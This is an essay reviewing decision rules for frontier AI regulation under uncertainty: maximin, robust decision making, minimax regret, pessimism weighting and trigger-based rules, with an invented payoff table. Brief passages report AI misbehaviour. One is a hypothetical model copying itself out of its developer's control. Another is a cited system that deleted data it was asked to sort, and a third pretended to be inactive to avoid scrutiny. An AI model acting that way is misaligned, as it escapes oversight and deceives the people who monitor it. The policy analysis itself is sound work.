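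Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) describes technological "miracles", which have a low or unknown probability and an extraordinarily high payoff, as a possible mirror image of worst cases. An AI system that cured most cancers would surely count. Someone impressed by miracles could replace maximin with its opposite, maximax, and pick the option with the best possible outcome. In the decision table, that option is to adopt no rule. Phillips-Robins quotes two legal scholars, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who consider maximin and maximax equally rational when probabilities are missing. If they are right, ignorance alone doesn't favour caution, and the case for caution has to rest on the claim that losing what people already have would be much worse than missing a miracle.

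How much a government gives up also depends on the rule. A month of testing delays a model's benefits by a month. The delay could matter a great deal to patients waiting for a treatment, but most people would get the same benefits slightly later. A ten-year halt would sacrifice far more, and many people who needed the benefits would die before receiving them. So frontier AI may well meet the second condition when the precaution is disclosure, incident reporting or a short test, but probably fails it when the precaution is a long halt.

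Defenders of heavier rules could adopt Jonathan Aldred's reading of the second condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats it as a claim about incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A government could then value medical advances highly and still refuse to accept any chance of extinction to get them. But this works only if some option guarantees safety. If every rule leaves some danger and no benefit can outweigh it, a government that has adopted licensing has the same reason to halt AI development, and then to confiscate the computers.

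Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster recommended maximin for nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Cheap, nutritious crops would have helped very poor people, and in an earlier essay he pointed out that a country without nuclear power is likely to burn more coal. Sensible people judged those gains small, and an official who makes the same judgment about AI could be equally wrong.

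### Maximin in the decision table

The worst payoffs in the decision table are −1000 with no rule, −400 with the testing duty and −300 with strict licensing. Licensing is therefore the maximin choice. Its payoff is 100 units higher than the testing duty's if AI proves catastrophic and 490 units lower if AI proves benign.

The size of the 490-unit loss does not affect the result. Maximin would still pick licensing if its payoff in the benign future fell from 500 to −390, because −390 is better than −400. The choice would also stay the same if licensing's advantage in the catastrophic future shrank from 100 units to 1.

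This example doesn't count against Rawls and Gardiner, because it doesn't meet their conditions. Most people would care about a gain of 490, and if a loss of 300 is acceptable, it's hard to see why a loss of 400 isn't, unless there is a threshold between the two, as when a society could recover from the smaller loss but not the larger. A government would need evidence of such a threshold to defend licensing on precautionary grounds.

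Their argument works well for choosing between no rule and the testing duty. The duty gives up 10 units in the benign future and saves 600 in the catastrophic one. If the invented figures were real, a government could adopt the duty without any view on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Objections to maximin

With its conditions attached, the argument is fairly obvious. Sunstein remarks that people should of course pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if they could, and most real disputes are about expensive precautions, which don't meet the second condition. The argument is still worth making because governments do neglect cheap precautions. A legislature might well reject the testing duty because nobody could tell it the odds, and the argument explains why that would be a mistake.

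Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term defect that the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject it. Sunstein thinks the objection doesn't apply, because such examples specify the probabilities, while the first condition requires them to be unknown. Someone who refuses a gamble when the odds are unknown might still accept it at some known odds.

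He concedes that the complaint has force under bounded uncertainty. If officials knew that the chance of a terrible outcome lay between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to spend heavily to avoid it. So maximin becomes harder to defend as people learn more about AI and narrow the range of plausible probabilities, even if they never reach a single figure.

The best-known objection is that strong precaution leads to paralysis. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers a principle under which any possible danger to people or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He argues that it forbids everything, including doing nothing, because caution has dangers of its own:

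- **Lost benefits.** Long drug trials protect patients from harmful medicines and deprive others of medicines that would have saved them.
- **Substitute risks.** If a strict arsenic limit makes public water expensive, people may turn to private wells that contain more arsenic.
- **The cost of compliance.** Poorer people tend to be less healthy, so an expensive rule can itself cause deaths.

In the law review article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) concludes that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". He gives the example of an arsenic rule that would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually or more than 100. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the rule might also have killed nearly 30 people a year. Other estimates put the figure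 at $15 million or $50 million, and he doesn't endorse any of them. A principle that reacts to every possible death would forbid both adopting the rule and not adopting it.

Defenders answer that this criticism targets an unusually crude version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Thirty possible deaths would not trigger a principle limited to catastrophes. Maximin can also still guide a decision, because it compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of not acting and favours the option whose worst outcome is less bad.

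Maximin may not support intervention, though. Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm the animals that drink there. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −12 without the treatment and −17 with it, so maximin supports leaving the lake alone. For AI, the result depends largely on what an official thinks a halt could lead to. If AI turned out to be the only way to develop a vaccine against an engineered pandemic in time, the worst outcome of a halt might be as bad as the worst outcome of carrying on, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

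Phillips-Robins also objects that the precautionary principle gives an official little more guidance than "Do something!" There are many possible precautions against a pandemic, money is limited, and some measures are incompatible with others. This is a fair objection to the general principle, but in law the necessity test helps in choosing among measures once a legislature has fixed the level of protection. The precautionary principle is then needed only to justify that level, which is still difficult when every measure leaves some danger.

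### Sunstein's repair

Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, still wants regulators to consider worst cases. He suggests that a regulator who lacks probabilities should ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what would be lost by following maximin. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly even when nobody knows the odds.

In one of his examples, allowing a new technology would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours a ban, but a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, and giving up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid it would be silly. If the worst case were a matter of life and death and the forgone benefit were small, the same comparison would favour the ban.

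In the decision table, the repair supports the testing duty but not licensing, because licensing sacrifices far more for a smaller further improvement in the worst case. Maximin only requires an official to rank the outcomes from best to worst, but the repair also requires knowing roughly how far apart they are. Sunstein admits that the method fails where nobody can judge those distances, as when a pandemic's death toll has to be weighed against an enormous public expense.

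The repair also deals with the problem of having many possible catastrophes. A country might face twenty with unknown probabilities, alongside ordinary disasters with chances as high as 90%. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophe or two and have nothing left for disasters that were almost certain to happen. A government worried about AI-designed pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control would have this problem within AI policy alone.

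Sunstein (2006) had earlier argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and uncertainty is different from risk. The first two would support precautions even if everyone knew the probabilities, so the principle can still hold if deep uncertainty turns out to be rare.

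He is harsher about maximin as a general policy, which he calls "a terrible idea" in the 2020 article because it would probably reduce well-being. Yet his 2024 essay ends with a position quite close to that of the people he criticises. He writes that no simple rule is enough in the hardest cases, but that strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. If the measures prove excessive, "well, so be it". He includes AI among his examples. He doesn't say how strong the measures should be, and a government choosing between a testing duty and a licence would still have to compare them.

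### Being cautious on behalf of others

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Ambiguity-averse people who lack precise probabilities decide as if the odds were unfavourable. Risk-avoidant people give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. Rawls's first condition belongs with ambiguity aversion. Risk avoidance leads to more moderate precaution, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed for climate policy.

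Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that maximin is either silent or blind. If it applies only when little is at stake apart from the disaster, it is silent about most real policies. If it applies more widely, those who use it ignore costs that plainly matter. In her alternative every outcome counts, but the worse ones count for more. For an option with two possible payoffs, the value is:

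Value = worse payoff + r(p) × (better payoff − worse payoff)

Here *p* is the probability of the better payoff, and r(p) is the weight the chooser gives it. If r(p) equals *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious chooser uses a smaller weight, such as *p* to the power of 2.5. The worse half of the possibilities then gets nearly five times as much weight as the better half. Buchak tentatively puts the limit of reasonable caution at about that point.

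The testing duty beats having no rule when −400 + 1390r > −1000 + 2000r, so r must be below 600/610. Licensing beats the testing duty when −300 + 800r > −400 + 1390r, so r must be below 100/590. Converting those weights back into probabilities gives these break-even points:

| Choice | Probability of catastrophe needed, expected value | Probability of catastrophe needed, cautious weighting |
|---|---:|---:|
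| Testing duty over no rule | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Licensing over testing duty | 83% | 51% |

Buchak thinks people may choose their own attitude to risk when only they will bear the consequences. When they decide for others whose attitudes they don't know, they should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A carpool driver whose rear seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. People who have never agreed to the risks of frontier AI, including future generations, are in the passengers' position.

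The analogy is weaker where delay is dangerous, such as when a passenger needs to get to hospital. In Buchak's climate example, future people would lose far less from caution than from the disaster, but with AI, some of them might die because caution delayed a cure. Buchak acknowledges that policies with both wonderful and terrible possible consequences raise further questions of fairness.

Her method also needs probabilities, though not exact ones. She suggests that if the estimates from all the available models or experts put the probability of catastrophe above the break-even point, they may all support precautions even if they differ in other ways. With the invented payoffs, a very cautious government could adopt the testing duty if its advisers all put that probability above 0.7%. It could adopt licensing on the same basis only if they all thought a catastrophe more likely than not.

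## The case for robust decision making

Suppose a government's advisers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 60%. Even with Buchak's cautious weighting, only some of these estimates support the testing duty. Supporters of robust decision making would rather look for a rule that all the advisers could accept, whoever turns out to be right, than wait for them to agree on the probability.

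Robust decision making (RDM) tests policies across many possible futures and seeks those that perform acceptably in most of them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method. Lempert (2025), one of those researchers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

The main argument for robust decision making is that a policy designed around one forecast is only as good as that forecast. Opponents can also attack such a policy by casting doubt on the forecast, even if the policy would have worked under others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects planning around one forecast to end either in gridlock over the assumptions or in overconfidence. People who will never agree on the odds may still agree on a measure, each for their own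 reasons. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that defence planners argue about how likely an attack is but don't wait for a consensus before preparing for it.

A robust rule usually performs somewhat worse than the best option for whichever future occurs. In the decision table, the testing duty is never the best option. It does 10 units worse than having no rule if AI proves benign, and 100 units worse than licensing if AI proves catastrophic. Supporters of RDM would still favour it, because each of the other two options can fall short of the best by hundreds of units.

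### How RAND's method works

In 1982, as a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to use their computer simulations of combat to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying that their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

RDM grew out of that debate. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) explains the distinction that the RAND researcher Steven Bankes drew between two uses of a model. In consolidative modelling, researchers gather what they know into one credible stand-in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many different models are plausible and run them all to see how the conclusions change. RDM uses models in the exploratory way, in five steps:

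1. Officials and the people affected list their goals, the options, the uncertainties and how they think these are connected. Analysts usually turn the connections into a computer model.
2. Analysts run the model for each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one future.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each option misses its goals. Algorithms help to find short descriptions, such as "demand is high and the drought lasts more than eight years".
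4. Officials compare what they would gain and lose by choosing one option over another in those conditions.
5. They revise the options or add new ones, and then repeat the process, often with harder futures.

Farber compares robust decision making (RDM) to a stress test, except that analysts also try the options in favourable conditions and revise them in response to the results. This revision also distinguishes RDM from the sensitivity checks in the European Commission's toolbox, where officials vary the assumptions to see how much the results change.

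Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable. The threshold can be a fixed standard, such as a minimum water level, or a limit on regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best available option in the same future.

### Planning for the Colorado River

RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where RAND uses the method. One of the largest applications was a study of the Colorado River that seven US states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began in 2010 and published in 2012. The river provides water and power to nearly 40 million people. Demand was rising, and climate change had made past flows a poor guide to future ones.

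The analysts combined six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate with many possible patterns of river flow, drawn from historical records, older climate evidence and climate models. This gave them 23,508 futures. They used the bureau's planning model to simulate the river month by month until 2060. The goals included keeping enough water flowing from the upper states to the lower ones and keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

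Existing management missed these goals in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Such conditions already appeared in the historical record.

The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In the simulation, a manager added the package's next measure whenever the reservoirs or recent river flows fell below set levels. When the water supply was declining, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused measures protected it less well but cost at most $5.25 billion.

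A later analysis compared adaptive plans like these with two fixed ones. Keeping current management did worst when the river was dry, and building everything did worst when it was wet. The adaptive plans avoided both extremes, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, so no plan worked in every future. If the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the measures would probably be inadequate, and the region would need bigger changes, such as water markets.

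That last result is a probability threshold, much like a break-even figure. The decision still involved probabilities, but RDM let the states compare plans for a long time before they needed one. The region then developed the measures with the least regret. Whether those measures were wise depends on rainfall over decades that are mostly still to come.

### A small version for the testing duty

An official can do something similar for AI without a computer. Let *c* be what the testing duty costs if AI proves benign, *e* the harm it avoids if AI proves catastrophic, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. The duty beats having no rule when:

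*p* × *e* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The decision table sets *c* at 10 and *e* at 600, but an official would be unsure of both, as well as of *p*. Suppose the official tries costs of 1, 10 and 100, avoided harms of 6, 60 and 600, and probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%, which makes 27 futures. The table shows the probabilities at which the duty beats having no rule.

| Cost if benign | Avoids 6 | Avoids 60 | Avoids 600 |
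|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 50% |
| 10 | none | 50% | 10%, 50% |
| 100 | none | none | 50% |

The duty is the better choice in only 10 of the 27 futures. If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, it is better whenever the harm it avoids exceeds its cost. At 10%, the harm avoided has to be more than nine times the cost, and at 1%, more than 99 times. An official who learned this might spend less time estimating the probability of catastrophe and more time finding out whether the tests work.

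The count does not measure how large the failures are. In expected value, the duty's worst shortfall is about 99 units, when it costs 100, avoids 6 and the probability of catastrophe is 1%. The worst shortfall from having no rule is about 300. A government that wants to be right in most futures would reject the duty, while one that wants to avoid large mistakes would adopt it. Both could call their choice robust. RDM analysts have several such criteria, and none is best in all circumstances.

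The next step is to revise the duty. Suppose officials shorten the tests so that the duty never costs more than 10, and the shorter tests avoid just as much harm. The duty is now the better choice in 12 futures, barely more than before, but its worst shortfall drops from 99 to about 10. If the shorter tests missed more dangerous models, officials would have to lower *e* and count again.

### Minimax regret

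Minimax regret is the decision rule that picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in any future is smallest. It needs no probabilities. In the original decision table, the best payoff is 1000 if AI proves benign and −300 if it proves catastrophic, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 0 | 700 | 700 |
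| Testing duty | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Strict licensing | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The testing duty does best by a wide margin under minimax regret, which counts missed benefits as well as harms. Maximin selected licensing from the same payoffs because it leaves out the 490 units that licensing gives up in the benign future. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

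Minimax regret doesn't always favour a mild measure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy across 100 modelled states of the world. Each candidate policy was the best for some state, so it had no regret there. The researchers looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100 states, and this criterion favoured faster emissions cuts.

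Minimax regret can also be equivalent to assuming a probability without stating it. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows the value of the current policy but only a range for the value of a new one. Minimax regret gives the same choice as believing that the new policy's value lies at the midpoint of the range. Similarly, if the only options in the decision table are no rule and the testing duty, minimax regret favours the duty whenever the harm it avoids exceeds its cost. An official who set the probability of catastrophe at 50% would reach the same conclusion. Sunstein rejects the 50% assumption as arbitrary, and it is just as arbitrary when it is left implicit.

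Adding an option can also change which of the existing options wins. Suppose officials consider a halt, which has a payoff of 150 in both futures because nobody builds the technology. The best payoff in the catastrophic future rises from −300 to 150. The largest regret becomes 1150 for no rule, 550 for the testing duty, 500 for licensing and 850 for the halt. Licensing now wins, although its payoffs and those of the testing duty haven't changed and the halt comes third. A lobbyist could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a measure that nobody intends to adopt.

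### Farber's pessimism factor

Farber thinks maximin is too blunt when precaution is expensive. Among the alternatives, he favours a rule that economists call α-maxmin, which weights each option's worst and best outcomes by a pessimism factor, α, between 0 and 1:

Value = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

If α is 1, this is maximin, and if α is 0, only the best outcome counts. Farber imagines two models of the same decision, one with an expected harm of $1 billion and the other with $10 billion, and no way to tell which is right. With an α of 0.7, an official with no further aversion to risk would treat the harm as $7.3 billion.

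He likes the rule because the arithmetic is simple and officials only have to answer three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? How optimistic or pessimistic should they be when balancing the two? He wants elected or appointed officials to answer these openly, so that experts don't hide the value judgments in a technical analysis.

In the decision table, however, every option has its best outcome in the benign future and its worst in the catastrophic one. The rule therefore gives the testing duty a value of 990 − 1390α, which is its expected-value formula with α in place of *p*. The same is true of the other two options, so the break-even points from the cost-benefit analysis (about 1.6% for the testing duty and 83% for licensing) also apply to α. An official who sets α at 0.5 makes the same choice as one who thinks the probability of catastrophe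 is 50%.

The claim to avoid probabilities is therefore weaker than it sounds. Officials must still pick a weight that has the same effect as a probability of catastrophe, and no evidence can show that the weight is wrong. A developer can challenge a probability of 50% by asking for the data, but has much less to dispute if the minister says that 0.5 is simply how pessimistic the government is. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who says the weight may reflect the size of the threat, pessimism and "possibly any hunch" about the probabilities, so it can still include a forecast.

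α doesn't always match *p*. If one option did worst when AI was benign and another did worst when AI was catastrophic, α would no longer represent the probability of either future. With more than two futures, the rule also leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst, so two options with the same extremes score equally even if one of them nearly always turns out better. Farber describes a variant that adds the expected value of the middle outcomes, but calculating it requires their probabilities.

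### Choosing the scenarios

Whichever rule officials use, they need a list of possible futures. Farber recommends established ways of writing scenarios, such as collecting judgments from people who haven't consulted one another, extending current trends and reading the same data under different assumptions. Climate researchers combine written storylines with numerical models. The UN's climate panel uses one set of scenarios for how societies might develop and another for greenhouse gas concentrations, and many research groups share them.

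Farber wants US agencies to standardise their scenarios where they can, which would save work and let people compare rules. He would also rewrite the White House guidance on uncertainty, basing it on the wording that agencies already use for gaps in environmental impact statements, which courts know how to interpret. The new text would refer to methods such as RDM and α-maxmin, and agencies could choose among the methods but would have to explain their choice. He made these proposals in 2022, and the passage he wanted to replace still applies because the 2003 guidance is back in force.

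The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD assigns them no probabilities and finds too little evidence to rule any out. Xavier wants public bodies to design rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up.

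### Rules with triggers and review dates

An adaptive rule states what a government will do now, what it will monitor and what it will change if certain signs appear. Germany's "emergency brake" during the pandemic was a simple example. Restrictions began when infections passed a set level, and the law had an expiry date.

*Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of storm-surge barriers in which raising a barrier as new information arrived could bring greater net benefits than following a fixed plan. But the flexible approach worked only if people could learn about real conditions, had time to do so before the damage began, and had institutions that could act promptly. A slow rise in AI-assisted fraud might meet these conditions. A sudden loss of control over an AI system might leave no time between the first clear sign and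 the harm.

The proposals for frontier AI differ in what a trigger would do. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, want planners to reconsider their assumptions when certain events occur, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Xavier goes further and wants predefined signs to automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, with a general review every three or six months.

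Mengesha observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have triggers in their safety policies, but that these are internal to each company and divided by type of hazard. They don't cover awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. Companies might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own triggers were met.

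A bad trigger can be worse than none. Mengesha warns that false alarms destroy credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed signs let harm build up. Using the decision table's figures, suppose a government starts with the testing duty and switches to licensing when a warning sign appears. A timely switch saves 100 units in a catastrophe, and a false alarm loses 490 units if AI is benign. If the sign misses half of all catastrophes and appears in a tenth of benign futures, the trigger gains an average of 50 units if there is a catastrophe and loses an average of 49 if AI is benign. It is then worth having only if the probability of catastrophe is about 50% or more. If false alarms fell to one in a hundred benign futures, a probability of about 9% would be enough. These figures assume that licensing stays in place permanently after a false alarm, so a review date that ended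 it early would make the trigger more attractive.

Other recent work shares the aim of robustness but doesn't use the modelling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and to keep its options open. It doesn't propose slowing AI development.

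### Can it work without a model of AI harm?

The Colorado study had a planning model and a long record of river flows, but nothing comparable exists for an AI catastrophe. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that the modelling of frontier AI risks is at an early stage compared with practice in other safety-critical fields, and that loss of control has no relevant historical data. Sarma and colleagues add that even the influential models of AI progress have not been independently validated.

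Supporters of exploratory modelling reply that robust decision making is meant for cases in which nobody can validate a single model. An early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures, in which emissions by mid-century differed by up to a factor of ten. It still found that combining taxes and subsidies did better than taxes alone unless climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily.

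But each of those futures had to reproduce about fifty years of economic growth and energy use. A model of AI takeover has no such history to match, so its builder could get almost any result by adjusting the assumptions. Cyberattacks are a better place to start because models of them can be compared with real attacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that breaks attacks into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each. Researchers have already applied it to nine cybersecurity risk models.

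The choice of futures can also decide the result. In the exercise with 27 futures, the testing duty won in 10. If the official replaces the 1% probability with 90%, the duty wins in 17, although nobody has learned anything about AI or testing. Counting futures in effect treats them as equally likely, which is the principle of insufficient reason again. RDM analysts can partly defend against this by searching for futures that would overturn their conclusion. In the carbon tax study, a search algorithm looked for counterexamples for most of the time the researchers spent writing their paper, and it found none that were plausible.

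Such a search covers only the possibilities included in the model, though. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of choice among "known unknowns", and the same limit applies here. Farber illustrates this with an urn that supposedly holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. If two models of a situation disagree completely, people probably don't understand the situation, and the urn may also contain green balls, which testing more combinations of red and blue won't reveal.

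In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a scenario where an AI-generated virus had been accidentally released and states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. Exercises like these can expose a missing legal power or a decision that takes too long, but they can't show how a licensing rule would perform in thousands of different futures.

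For now, the case for using RDM on frontier AI rests on its record in other fields. Ziosi and colleagues report that even established methods of risk management and safety engineering have seen comparatively limited use on frontier AI, and Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested his framework empirically. The evidence from other fields is also weaker than the number of applications suggests. Researchers have tried RDM's tools in laboratories and with working planners, but its developers say they need far more evidence on whether it leads to better decisions.

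## The case for waiting for evidence

A government that can't model AI harm well enough for robust decision making could hold off on heavy rules until it knows more. People who recommend this object to licensing or a halt because either would take away real freedoms to prevent a disaster that may not be possible. Few of them think AI is harmless, and most support lighter rules that would help whether or not the danger is real.

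### Estimates without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI catastrophe with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases reveal nothing about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
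- **A reliable model.** Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones and use physics to work out which would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and politics.
- **Personal judgment.** This is all that remains for AI, and the resulting estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

A good track record wouldn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing that the first is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster who routinely put one-in-a-million dangers at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

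These problems matter when governments use the estimates to make policy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state must justify its use of power, and may not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government banned the open release of AI models, people who would have benefited from those models would lose out because of a guess. So those who want restrictions have to defend their figures against the suspicion that they are too high. But the essay sets aside the reasons why forecasters might be guessing too low.

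The essay favours policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, rather than doing nothing. A reader commented that such policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems right. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is surprisingly confident given that they trust nobody's estimates on the subject.

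### How the argument has changed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate powerful models in a few companies. A flaw in one model could then affect everything built on it, and only those companies' staff would have the access needed for safety research.

If they are right, knowing the probability of catastrophe might not be enough to justify licensing. The decision table gives licensing a payoff of −300 if AI proves catastrophic. If concentration lowered that to −500, licensing would be worse than the testing duty in both futures, and no probability of catastrophe could justify it. To answer this, supporters of licensing need evidence that it makes extinction less likely, not just arguments about how bad extinction would be.

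In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, in the same category. The possibility that research will resolve the uncertainty is a good reason to wait if somebody is doing that research, as astronomers were for the asteroid.

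By 2026 the two had moved to a sliding scale. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say the case for an intervention must be stronger if it:

1. responds to anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm;
2. restricts people who aren't directly responsible, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse;
3. bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

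They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification where a less restrictive measure could deal with the danger. They rank voluntary commitments to evaluate models before release fairly low on the scale, and think such evaluations could give defenders time to prepare. Instead of repeating the premise about beliefs that reasonable people can reject, the essay uses something close to the necessity test combined with Alexy's second law, under which a heavier interference needs firmer evidence.

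Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm from any source. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, and could require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions give society little extra time to prepare. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together. A government that waits for evidence about AI without strengthening its defences does nothing to reduce the risk.

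### Regulating particular uses

Bronwyn Howell reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, she argues that conventional risk management requires knowing what might go wrong, but generative AI models keep adapting and operate within complex human systems that nobody fully understands. Officials can't write rules to prevent harms they can't foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses and concentrate on redress, possibly through insurance.

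The institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) likewise favors case-based rules for specific applications over general regulation of the technology. That works well for software that screens job applicants, because officials know what discrimination looks like, they can compare outcomes for different groups, and a court can compensate people wrongly rejected.

Howell's approach works badly for an AI-designed pathogen. Making one is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it would ignore another rule about how AI may be used. Nobody could compensate the victims of a global pandemic. Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, so a harm too novel for risk management will also be hard to insure. Howell therefore has a good case against general rules aimed at ordinary, compensable harms, but a much weaker one against special rules for catastrophes.

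### Tokson's replies

The law professor Matthew Tokson answered Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay within a few weeks, in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He first replies that governments often regulate before anyone has precise numbers, as they have for climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

This reply refutes the claim that a rule must wait for a reliable probability. The EU banned virginiamycin without one. But it doesn't show that any particular AI rule is justified, and Narayanan and Kapoor never opposed all regulation. Tokson also appeals to maximin, which does little to support expensive rules.

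His second reply is that the premise about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Taken literally, it would, since reasonable people disagreed about Germany's pandemic curfew and the benzene limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a belief counts as open to rejection only if it lacks serious evidence. The premise would then require little more than the EU courts do when they refuse to accept a purely hypothetical risk, and some dangers from frontier AI might meet that standard. So the premise is either too strict to be believable or too weak to rule out much AI regulation. Their 2026 scale avoids this dilemma because it grades restrictions by how much justification they need.

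Tokson's third reply is that one can divide an extinction scenario into parts, use precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. AI already outperforms people at chess and Go, which bears on whether it could surpass them generally. One system that was supposed to sort data deleted all of it, and another pretended to be inactive so that researchers wouldn't scrutinise it. The extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate the planet, which is a precedent for what a more capable species can do to others.

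Splitting the scenario into parts helps, because no single precedent has to resemble the whole catastrophe, but multiplying the parts' probabilities is less convincing. Suppose the precedents show only that each of three parts has a probability between 10% and 90%, given the parts before it. The product is then between 0.1% and 73%. That range includes the break-even point of 1.6%, so it doesn't settle whether the testing duty is worth its cost. Tokson's precedents are better evidence that the danger is plausible than that it has any particular probability.

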